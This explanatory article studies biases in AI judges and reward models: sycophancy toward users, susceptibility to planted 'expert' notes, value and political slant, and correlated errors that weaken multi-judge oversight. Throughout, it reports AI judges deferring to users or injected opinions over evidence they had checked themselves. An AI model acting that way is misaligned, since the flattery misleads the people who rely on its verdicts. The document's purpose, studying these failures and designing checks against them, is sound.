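Most of these benchmarks measure how models answer users, and resisting a stated view may be easier when judging. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models endorse a user's counterargument more often when it arrives as a follow-up message than when they evaluate both positions side by side, as a judge normally does.

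Showing a model both sides of a dispute together does not remove the bias toward the user's side. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning, with a full account from each party. They labelled one account "my side" and the other "their side" and asked the model whom it supported. They then repeated the test with the labels swapped, and presented the accounts in both orders.

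If a model's score gap in favour of one party is q + b when that party is the user and q − b when it isn't, then b, the push towards the user, is half the difference between the two gaps. The push averaged about 4.7 for GPT-4.1 and about 8 for Qwen2.5 7B. In an evenly balanced dispute (q = 0), a push of 4.7 gives a confidence of 0.99, so a threshold of 0.9 would keep a verdict that depends entirely on who is asking.

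These are older models, and newer judges may do better. Part of the 0.99 may also reflect general overconfidence, which GPT-4.1 mini showed in the Indeed study. The average doesn't describe every case, since GPT-4.1 sided against the user in a minority of disputes.

Telling the judge to be fair worked badly. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be biased in the user's favour, it became biased against the user, with a push of about −3. Qwen remained strongly biased under every instruction they tried. Replacing "my side" and "their side" with random letters removes the bias by construction, because the prompt no longer shows which party is the user.

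### The same two answers with and without an opinion

Suppose a user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Answer A says it does, and answer B says studies have found no link. The relevant humans prefer B. A developer can give the judge the same two answers with three versions of the question. In this example, which uses invented figures, B leads by 2.5 on quality, and there is a push of 5 toward whichever answer agrees with the user.

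| Opinion in the prompt | Score gap toward A | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | B, right | 0.92 |
| "I'm pretty sure it does." | +2.5 | A, wrong | 0.92 |
| "I'm pretty sure it doesn't." | −7.5 | B, right | 0.999 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the developer keeps the label in every row. The first two verdicts contradict each other but have the same confidence, so neither score alone shows that anything is wrong. Comparing the verdicts reveals the problem, because the only thing that changed is a sentence that has no bearing on arthritis. The change in the score gap, from −2.5 to +2.5, also shows how strongly that sentence affects the judge, so the test can detect a bias that is too weak to change the verdict on this pair but might change it on a closer one.

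The developer could then use the verdict from the version with no opinion, which fixes the error here. But if the user had written, "My knuckles have been swollen for weeks, so I'm pretty sure cracking them has given me arthritis," deleting that sentence would remove the symptoms along with the opinion, and the judge couldn't see why an answer that recommends seeing a doctor deserves to win. Removing only the belief would be better, but that can also discard useful context. An answer that explains why the belief is mistaken is more helpful to someone who holds it, but a judge that can't see the belief may treat the explanation as padding.

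Some opinions can't be removed from the prompt because the judge needs them, as when a user asks for feedback on an argument or for a speech defending their view. Automatic removal is also unreliable. In a related test on decisions about people, Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 write its own prompts with race and gender removed, and it left in gendered pronouns 18–33% of the time.

A milder change is to keep the opinion but attribute it to someone else. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that small models adopted a wrong answer less often when the prompt introduced it with "They believe" than with "I believe". The user's claimed expertise made almost no difference.

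A changed verdict can reflect either bias or lost context, so sending the comparison to a human reviewer is safer than automatically trusting either version. The reviewer may share the bias, but routing by confidence alone would not have sent the comparison to a person at all. The test needs a second judge call only for prompts that state an opinion.

### A verdict suggested in the judge's instructions

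Judges often receive notes along with the work they assess, such as a reviewer's comment or the result of an automated check. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether such a note can mislead a judge that can gather its own evidence. The judges could run code, query databases or search the web, depending on the task. They passed or failed one piece of work by an AI agent at a time, instead of comparing two answers, and independent checks established the right verdict.

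Each judge ran three times without a note, and the majority verdict was taken as its answer. It then ran three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The second column shows how many right verdicts the note overturned. The last column also counts the wrong verdicts it corrected.

| Judge | Right verdicts overturned | Accuracy without note | Accuracy with opposing note |
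|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 74.7% | 75.1% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. Rates also varied by task, from 3% for Sonnet on software fixes to 77% for Qwen on database work, though the Qwen figure covers only 47 cases. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted only skimming the work overturned about 11% of correct verdicts on average.

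Gathering evidence did not stop judges from agreeing with views stated in the prompt. The study tested only judges with tools, so evidence may still have reduced the effect. For the two Claude models, longer investigations were somewhat more likely to end in an overturned verdict, perhaps because harder cases take longer. In 67–75% of these models' overturned verdicts, a panel of AI models found that the judge had reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

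Some deference is reasonable, since the judge couldn't know that the expert was invented. Deference is harder to defend when the judge has already confirmed the facts. In one case, a judge checked a database and found that all 200 records had arrived, but still failed the work because the expert had failed it. The judge's confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.70, so a threshold of 0.9 would have sent this verdict to a person.

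In another case, about instruments in a museum, the verdict changed from a correct pass at 0.82 confidence to a wrong fail at 0.92. Routing by uncertainty would have sent the correct verdict to a person and accepted the wrong one. These cases are illustrations, and the study does not measure how often each pattern occurs.

The wording and source of the note matter. In a further test, Sonnet marked which types of error a piece of work contained. When a list of errors was attributed to a domain expert, Sonnet accepted about 80% of the types it had previously left unmarked, compared with 38% when the list was attributed to an earlier AI judge. A developer who sends a comparison to another judge should therefore leave out the first judge's verdict.

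Evidence on claims about majority opinion is less direct. Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Aliakbar Mehdizadeh and Martin Hilbert on how simulated peer pressure sways models. Lukassen and colleagues recommend deleting statements about what most people prefer, which can discard real evidence because the judge's task is to predict what people prefer. Suppose the judge favours B by 2.5 and then reads a report that most people prefer A, from a source that is right 70% of the time. If the report is independent of the judge's other evidence, it should move the gap by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The judge would still pick B, but with a confidence of 0.84, so the comparison would go to a human. If the judge treats the report as 99.5% reliable, the gap moves by 5.3 and the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.94.

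Telling the judge to distrust earlier reviews reduces both the harm and the benefit of the note. When Brown and colleagues tested this remedy on Sonnet, the share of right verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18% to 5%, and the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected fell from 30% to 12%. Across all four judges, about a third of the corrections came from a useful check that the judge had skipped when it ran without the note. To keep those corrections, a developer can run the judge with and without the note and have a person review the cases where the verdict changes.

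## Slant in the values a judge applies

A judge's own leanings can slant its verdict even when the prompt states no opinion. When a principle calls for the more "respectful" or "objective" answer, the judge has to decide what that word means for the two answers it is comparing. Value slant is a consistent tendency to settle such questions in favour of one set of moral, political or cultural values. It is harder to call an error than a preference for padding is, because careful readers may disagree about which of the two answers is better.

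### One public principle with two readings

Some developers have taken principles from the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. As Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe, software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each proposal as

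P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

The cutoff was about 0.72, which a proposal reaches if 85% of each group supports it. The researchers reworded the most popular proposals as principles, and a language model used them to compare answers. They had no direct measure of whether the trained model followed the principles, and they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

One principle was "Choose the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic." Such wording won broad support in the votes, but its supporters may have meant different things by it. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that vague wording helps laws pass because each side can read its own meaning into the text.

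Suppose a user asks whether rent control helps tenants. Answer A gives equal space to the arguments for and against. Answer B says most studies find that it protects existing tenants but reduces the supply of rental housing. If "objective" means balanced, A is better. If it means following the evidence, B is better. Say each answer wins by a score gap of 3 on its own reading, which gives a confidence of 0.95. If the judge puts a weight w on the evidence reading, then

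P(B wins) = 0.95w + 0.05(1 − w)

A judge that is unsure which reading to use (w = 0.5) gives B a probability of 0.5, so the pair goes to a human. A judge that almost always uses the evidence reading (w = 0.98) gives 0.93, and a developer with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the label. If the people who voted for the principle are evenly split between the two readings, half of them would reverse that label. The 0.93 reflects how well B fits the judge's reading and doesn't depend on how many voters share that reading.

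A judge can also interpret the same principle differently from topic to topic. If it rewards following the evidence on climate change but rewards balance on rent control, both labels favour the political left, even though each is defensible on its own. The model trained on the public principles drew a similar line between topics. Huang and colleagues found it more likely than a comparison model to explain that the moon landing was real, but it seemed to decline political survey questions more often. The principle's wording, "regardless of topic", doesn't specify where to draw that line.

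### How differently judges read the same rule

He et al. gave five open models 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles and asked whether real chatbot answers complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the answers. For a rule about showing a desire solely for humanity's benefit, at least one model disagreed on more than 85% of the answers, probably in part because the rule barely applies to most everyday requests. All five models also leaned, on average, towards the broad reading of a rule when a narrow reading led to the opposite verdict.

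Giving judges more detailed rules doesn't remove this slant. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had three stronger judges check 5,000 answers against OpenAI's model spec, a long public document on how its models should behave. Any two judges agreed on 68–77% of the answers. Corrected for chance, agreement among the three was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. The researchers designed the questions to make values conflict, so agreement on ordinary questions should be higher.

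In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and the answer supplied one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. Both readings are reasonable, and a developer who used only one of these judges would not have seen the other reading.

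### Values inherited from the base model

A judge picks up some of its leanings before it sees any labelled comparisons. Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model, called the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer.

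Compared with each other, the Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". When one developer trained both kinds on the same preference data, the Llama version gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variations of "Love".

The researchers found the same difference in the base models. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, then ln(q / p) acts like a reward. It shows which words training would have to encourage to turn Gemma into Llama. To discount words that neither model would use, the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

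½(p + q) × ln(q / p)

"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap generally grew with model size. Choosing a larger model from the same family therefore seems unlikely to remove it.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own Gemma and Llama reward models on identical data to see how long the difference lasts. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. The gap largely disappeared only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write.

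The results suggest that a developer with a small dataset can noticeably change a judge's values by changing only the base model. More data may not help if an AI judge with the same leanings supplies the labels. However, one-word answers differ greatly from the paragraphs that judges usually compare, and neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake.

### Whose opinions judges favour

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu et al., 2025) compared the leanings of six judges, two of them reward models, with the World Values Survey, which covers more than 100 countries. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that took opposite positions on survey questions. When given no information about the user, the judges strongly favoured secular answers, such as those that gave little importance to God or national pride, and moderately favoured self-expression over economic and physical security. About 29% of survey respondents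 hold this combination of values, and 41% hold the opposite one. Some of the lean could come from GPT-4o, if it wrote the secular answers better.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven older reward models on US opinion surveys. The models were fairly consistent about which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best matches were people from the South with less formal education, which is hard to reconcile with a strong secular lean. The method may explain part of the conflict. Elle converted each model's scores for the survey answers into probabilities and compared those with the spread of answers in each group. A model that scores every option about equally will match whichever group's answers are most evenly spread, whatever values the model has.

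Political results also depend on the test. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) looked at 293 survey questions on which US partisans differ substantially. Six models matched Democrats more closely than Republicans on 75–82% of them. But as the title suggests, part of this lean may come from the models' guesses about who is asking.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, also found that models leaned left on a Swiss political questionnaire. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, they looked more centrist. Two of them voted no 83–94% of the time, at similar rates on progressive and conservative proposals. Both political studies tested models as respondents, so their results may not apply to judging.

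A developer might try to fix a slant by telling the judge whose values to apply. In Ghate and colleagues' test, judges got over 99% of pairs right when the prompt contained only the relevant preferences. That score is partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes with that kind of prompt. With a full profile of about 200 value statements plus style preferences, the best judge got only about 75% right. When a user's values and preferred style pointed to different answers, and the prompt didn't say which mattered more, the judges usually followed the style.

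Elle instead told reward models which demographic group to represent, for example with "I was born as a female", and found that most models matched the group better without the instruction. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest stating the relevant value directly instead of naming a group and leaving the judge to infer the group's values.

### Judges that agree can share a slant

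A developer who trusts verdicts because several judges agree on them can still miss a slant the judges share, just as a developer who reruns one judge can miss that judge's slant. A shared slant moves every judge's score by the same amount, so it cancels when the scores are compared. Two judges can agree closely whether the shared slant is 0 or 50 points, and averaging the scores of more judges who share it doesn't remove it. Judges can also share errors on questions with right answers, which the next section covers.

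*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) puts models through political role-plays and has three judges rate the answers, with totals running from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Khetan and Khetan chose Grok 4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini as judges because they had shown different political leanings in earlier tests. Before relying on the judges, Khetan and Khetan had them score three control texts.

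| Control text | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +50.1 | 7.8 |
| Balanced | +15.5 | 1.6 |
| Right-leaning | −62.3 | 10.6 |

The judges agreed most closely on the balanced text, and they placed it to the left of centre. In the benchmark's main scoring, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.84 to 0.91. A developer who looked only at that agreement would have had no reason to question whether the scale was centred correctly. The control text revealed the problem because the researchers knew what its score should be.

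The scoring rules could account for most of the +15.5. The judges rate ten traits from 0 to 20, with 10 as the midpoint, and each trait has a weight that counts towards the left or the right. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as left and "moral certainty" as right. A balanced text will usually show plenty of nuance and little certainty. If it scores 18 on nuance, 4 on certainty and 10 on everything else, its total is

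(18 − 10) × 0.875 + (4 − 10) × (−1) = 7 + 6 = +13

The judges had different leanings but shared a rubric, which also suggests that the rubric is the source of the slant, though one balanced text is too little evidence to be sure. A rubric is easier to correct than a model's values, but checking whether the judges agree does not detect a problem in either.

### Whose label is right

Whether a slanted label counts as a confident error depends on whose preferences the judge is supposed to match. Suppose the judge confidently picks answer B over answer A, and users fall into two equally large groups. In group X, 80% prefer A, but in group Y only 30% do. A developer who recruits reviewers from group X will probably count the label as an error, but one who recruits from group Y probably won't.

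| Reviewers | Share preferring A | The judge's choice of B |
|---|---|---|
| Half X, half Y | 55% | Wrong |
| 90% X, 10% Y | 75% | Wrong |
| 10% X, 90% Y | 35% | Right |

If most reviewers come from group Y, checking more labels only makes the developer surer that the judge is right. Such recruitment is common. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared a panel of three AI judges with three people, all volunteers from the researchers' own lab, who rated the political stance of 100 answers. The correlation was 0.63. A correlation would also stay the same if the panel placed every answer one point too far left.

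People can disagree about which answer is better even when they agree on what they observe. In an example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human raters found one answer more cautious and the other more direct, but five preferred the direct answer and two the cautious one. The 21 AI judges split similarly, 13 to 8, so a varied panel can sometimes reflect such a disagreement.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that AI judges named a winner about as often when human annotators were divided as when they largely agreed. A judge can name a winner without being confident, but the finding suggests that judges don't reliably detect when people disagree. If so, a router that relies on the judge's uncertainty would keep labels that a large minority of people reject.

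### When an apparent slant is accuracy

An apparent slant may also be correct. If one side of a dispute makes more false claims, an accurate judge will favour the other side more often, and forcing an even split would make the judge less accurate. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) offers some support for this. The researchers trained reward models on datasets of true and false statements, after removing explicitly political content. In 11 of 12 cases, the models still scored left-leaning political statements higher on average than right-leaning ones.

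Even if the left-leaning statements were more accurate, that can't fully explain why the models preferred them, because some of the statements were about values. One that Khetan and Khetan quote says LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as other citizens, and facts alone can't settle what rights people should have. The models may have learned a style that true statements share with left-leaning ones, or kept a left-leaning preference from their base models.

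A judge's slant can also come from a principle that the developer chose deliberately. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that training a model to be aligned inevitably moves it to the left. If a developer asks for answers that avoid offence, and this favours one side, the judge may be applying the principle correctly. People who object to the result then disagree with the principle, and more accurate judging won't resolve that disagreement.

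A developer can separate the factual part of a comparison from the rest. In the rent control example, reviewers can check whether B describes the research correctly. Whether "objective" calls for that description or for equal space is a separate question, and the judge's confidence is no reason to accept its answer.

### Mirrored prompts

A developer can test for slant without deciding which side is right by swapping the sides and checking whether the judge applies the same standard. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and another asks for one in favour of looser laws. For each request, answer A only argues for the requested side, while answer B adds a paragraph of objections. Suppose A's score minus B's is 3 for stricter laws and −0.4 for looser ones. As in Christian and Mazor's test with disputes, half the difference between these gaps measures the slant, which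 here is 1.7 towards the plain essay when it supports stricter laws. The average of the gaps, 1.3, is the judge's general preference for plain essays. The judge prefers the plain essay for stricter laws with a confidence of 0.95 and the essay with objections for looser laws with a confidence of 0.6. If people review only labels with a confidence below 0.9, they see just the second one. Without the slant, both labels would have a confidence of 0.79 and people would review both.

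*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models write about international conflicts. Each pair of prompts described the same imaginary future incident, such as a war crime, with the two countries swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated how unequally each model had treated the two versions, from 0 to 15. All seven were less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about invented countries and real ones without recent conflicts, by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

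The study's controls would be just as useful for testing a judge. Two long answers always differ, so the researchers measured how much the answers changed when they only reworded the opening sentence. Swapping countries in conflict or tension changed the answers by 1.24 points more than rewording did, compared with 0.57 for the control countries. The researchers also hid the countries' names from Claude in case it was biased. Hiding the names lowered the scores for real rivals by only 0.2 points more than the scores for invented countries.

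Mirrored prompts need interchangeable sides. An essay saying that vaccines do more harm than good is not interchangeable with one saying they do more good than harm, because the evidence strongly favours the second. Khetan and Khetan suggest pairing the right to refuse service on grounds of faith with the obligation to serve regardless of faith, but a judge could have legitimate reasons to treat those positions differently. A mirrored test also can't detect a preference that affects both sides equally. The two models that voted no on most Swiss referendums might pass a left–right test despite their strong preference for the status quo.

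### Agreement reported by group

Another test compares the judge's labels with those of each group of people separately. If the judge agrees with 90% of the labels from group X and 60% of those from group Y, an overall average would hide the difference.

The developer should also compare the 60% with how often members of Y agree with each other. If they agree only 62% of the time, the judge does nearly as well as another member would. If they agree 85% of the time, they share a standard that the judge isn't applying. The developer should make the same comparison for the kept labels alone.

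For public principles, this could reveal differences in interpretation that a vote on wording alone misses. After participants approve a principle, both groups could label a sample of answers under it. If they choose different answers, the developer knows that the principle has more than one reading and can ask participants which they meant. Until then, it is safer to send comparisons on that topic to people from both groups, however confident the judge is.

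Once participants have chosen a reading, the developer can add it to the principle. He et al. tested instructions like this, such as telling judges to read a rule narrowly, on the five rules their judges disputed most. Most of the instructions reduced disagreement, although for some rules only a few did. Telling judges to read a rule broadly can also make them more consistent, so greater agreement doesn't show which reading the public wanted.

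## Whether a second AI judge catches the first one's confident errors

A developer who can't rely on a judge's own confidence could ask a second judge to label the same comparisons and have a person review the ones they disagree on. The developer could also ask several judges and keep the majority's choice. Both methods depend on the judges making their mistakes on different comparisons.

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

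0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If all three err on the same comparisons, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than one judge.

Routing by disagreement has the same weakness. In the running example, the developer keeps 8,000 labels, of which 400 are wrong. Suppose a second judge also gets 400 of the 8,000 wrong.

| Share of the first judge's errors that the second repeats | Disagreements sent to people | Errors caught | Errors left |
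|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 760 | 380 | 20 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 96% | 32 | 16 | 384 |

In the last row, the second judge catches almost none of the first judge's errors, though a developer might find their 99.6% agreement on the labels reassuring.

### Majority votes with partly shared errors

Real judges fall between these extremes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* predicts a majority's accuracy from ρ, the correlation between the errors of different votes. It lets q, the chance that a vote is right, vary from one comparison to the next. If p is the average accuracy, q follows a beta distribution with parameters

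α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

When ρ is high, q is close to 0 or 1 on most comparisons, so the votes mostly agree, even when they are wrong. The table applies the formula to three judges that are each right 80% of the time.

| Correlation | Majority is right | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 85.1% | 3.4% |
| 0.4 | 82.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.56 | 81.2% | 10.0% |
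| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% |

The last column gives the errors that routing by disagreement would miss. At a correlation of 0.56, they make up half of each judge's errors.

The study checked the formula on juries made of repeated votes from one judge. Predictions that assumed independence were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 9.3 on another. Allowing for correlation cut the median error to 0.8 and 0.4 points. The researchers estimated the correlation, ρ, from the juries' own votes, so the close fit doesn't show that the formula would predict a new jury's accuracy. Juries of different models also did worse than independence predicts, but the study reports the correction only for juries of one model.

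### Judges with different designs

A second judge that works differently from the first might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared two decision models that return only probabilities, JEV and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models that reason before answering: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judged the same 5,003 items, drawn from nine sets with human labels. For each item, the models rated one text on one criterion, such as how engaging a reply is, rather than comparing texts.

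In seven of the sets, most criteria had several ordered levels. Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of these sets, 84 per model, and looked at the three language models' verdicts on them. Of the 252 verdicts on JEV's errors, 242 (96.0%) gave exactly the same wrong answer as JEV.

Some repetition would occur even without shared mistakes, for example if every judge tends to mark harshly. To account for this, the researchers counted how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. At those rates, the language models would have repeated 50.3% of the errors if their own errors were independent. They repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

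JEV's repeated errors peaked in its top confidence band on all seven datasets. The table shows this pattern on HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot answers.

| JEV's confidence | JEV's errors | Repeated by the language models | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 24 | 27.8% | 13.1% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 72 | 44.6% | 22.3% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 38 | 65.8% | 26.6% |
| 0.75 or more | 47 | 89.4% | 41.1% |

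A second judge would therefore be least likely to disagree with JEV's confident errors, which it was meant to catch, and most likely to disagree with the low-confidence ones, which a confidence threshold already sends to people.

One possible reason is that JEV is confident when a criterion's wording clearly favors one answer. Other models given the same wording would then choose that answer too, and all of them would be wrong when the human label follows an unwritten convention. In one set of dialogues, JEV's 12 most confident errors all called a reply "Dull" when the human label was "Somewhat interesting" or "Interesting". The language models agreed with JEV in 35 of 36 verdicts. If this is the explanation, adding the convention to the rubric might help more than adding judges, but the study didn't test that.

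Changing how the language models worked made little difference. They still repeated 95–97% of JEV's confident errors when they read the whole rubric at once, when they reasoned for longer, and when the researchers switched to each company's more expensive model. But two of those three models were older than the cheaper ones, and they weren't reliably more accurate.

The samples of confident errors are small, and many of the errors are debatable. On items with several raters, JEV made 72 confident errors, 62 of them where the raters had disagreed. But disagreement among raters can't explain the result on HealthBench, a set of medical chatbot answers that the researchers sampled separately. Physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 HealthBench errors, and the language models repeated JEV's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, against 10 expected.

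The Decider's confident errors on student essays were an exception, since the language models repeated them slightly less often than expected. All 36 of the language models' verdicts were still wrong, but most gave a different wrong level from the Decider's, so routing by disagreement would have sent many of these items to a person. When two judges choose between two answers and both are wrong, they must have picked the same answer, so routing by disagreement can't catch the error.

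### Why cascades between AI judges gain little accuracy

Rao and Callison-Burch also replayed their recorded verdicts as cascades, with a decision model first and a language model as the fallback when its confidence was low. A cascade's accuracy minus that of its fallback alone is

share of items kept × (first judge's accuracy on them − fallback's accuracy on them)

A cascade and its fallback judge alone give the same verdicts on the items passed to the fallback, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the items the first judge keeps. In one HelpSteer2 cascade, JEV kept 85.5% of the items and passed the rest to Gemini. Gemini was right on 43% of the passed items and JEV on only 14%, so passing them on helped. But on the kept items, JEV was right 54.5% of the time and Gemini 56.1%. The cascade was therefore about 1.4 points less accurate than Gemini alone.

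A cascade can beat its fallback only if the first judge keeps items that it gets right and the fallback would get wrong. Such items are rare because the judges make many of the same errors. With the inexpensive fallbacks, the best cascade beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points, even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose its threshold. The Decider's cascades gained at most 1.7 points, largely because the Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine sets. The cascade of JEV and GPT-6 in the first section beat GPT-6 by 0.9 points.

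On most of the sets, a cascade that matched the best language model cost less than half as much. This is partly because the judges share errors. Keeping JEV's confident verdicts loses little accuracy if the fallback would have made the same mistakes, but those mistakes remain in the data.

A jury that took the middle verdict of the three language models was never significantly more accurate than the best judge, and it matched JEV's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 confident errors.

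### Shared errors among stronger judges

Rao and Callison-Burch tested no flagship models, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested them on comparisons between two answers in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91–93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench 2 correctly. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

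If two judges have the same error rate e, the chance that the second repeats an error by the first is

e + ρ(1 − e)

With e = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, that is about 0.6, so a second flagship judge would disagree with about 40% of the first one's errors. That is much better than the 4% for JEV's most confident errors, but the 40% covers errors at every level of confidence, and the study doesn't report the figure for confident errors alone.

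Choosing a judge from another company made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

Earlier studies found that models' errors become more alike as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies.

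Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so they measured

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how much two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The measure uses the probabilities the models give each option and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. It was higher for more accurate models, including pairs from different developers.

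This similarity also affects judging. Kim and colleagues showed that a judge that relies on its own answers overrates weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. Switching to another company's judge may therefore reduce self-preference without removing it.

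Wrong benchmark labels could account for some of the shared errors. When a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly appear to err together. Suppose two judges err independently on 5% of comparisons, and 3% of the labels are wrong. Their measured errors would then have a correlation of about 0.33. The effect is largest for strong judges, which make few real errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) notes that AI models supplied some of RewardBench 2's labels, so the 0.56 may be too high. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation for the HealthBench result, because the physicians were nearly always unanimous.

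### What disagreement is still good for

Disagreement between judges still shows where errors are more likely. Kohli had nine judges from seven model families label 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and compared the judges' majority label with that of 100 people.

| Judges' votes | Sentence pairs | Majority is right | Majority's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 319 | 90.9% | 29 |
| Divided | 681 | 63.1% | 251 |

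Sending every divided vote to a person would catch about 90% of the majority's errors. But a person would have to review 68% of the pairs, and reviewing the same number at random would catch 68% of the errors. The method works better than chance but saves little labour on such ambiguous material.

The 29 errors on unanimous votes show that agreement among judges doesn't prove a verdict correct. If the nine judges erred independently, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong, but 9.1% were. By the formula for correlated votes used earlier for repeated runs, the nine judges provided as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the equivalent number to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

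A single dissenting vote can be useful when the majority is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, and models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so at least one disagreed with the majority on about nine-tenths of its errors. A majority vote discards that dissent, but a person who reviewed those questions could have corrected the errors. If every judge shares a bias, like the political slant in the previous section, there may be no dissent at all.

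### Choosing the second judge

A second judge's errors can have a low correlation with the first one's because the second judge makes many mistakes of its own, so a developer who chooses a judge for its low correlation may get an inaccurate one. In Hossain and colleagues' data, strong models were right on 89% of comparisons and small open models on 66%, and the correlation between the two groups' errors was 0.07. The table gives estimates, based on these averages, of what each kind of second judge would add to a strong first judge that makes 110 errors in 1,000 comparisons.

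| Second judge | Disagreements sent to people | First judge's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model from another company | 114 | 57 |
| Small open model | 354 | 62 |

The small model catches five more errors, but people have to review 240 more comparisons. A developer should therefore compare candidates by how many errors they catch for a given amount of human review.

Known biases can narrow the choice of a second judge. If the first judge favours long answers, a second that mildly prefers short ones will disagree with more of its errors than one that shares the bias. To catch errors caused by self-preference, a model from another developer is a sensible candidate, although it may still make the same factual mistakes.

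The developer must then test the candidates on human-labelled comparisons. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest using the labelled items used to set the routing threshold. The developer finds the first judge's confident errors among them and counts how many each candidate repeats. The candidate's error rate on similar items gives the number of repeats to expect by chance. The developer should also count the correct labels that each candidate disputes, because people will have to review those too.

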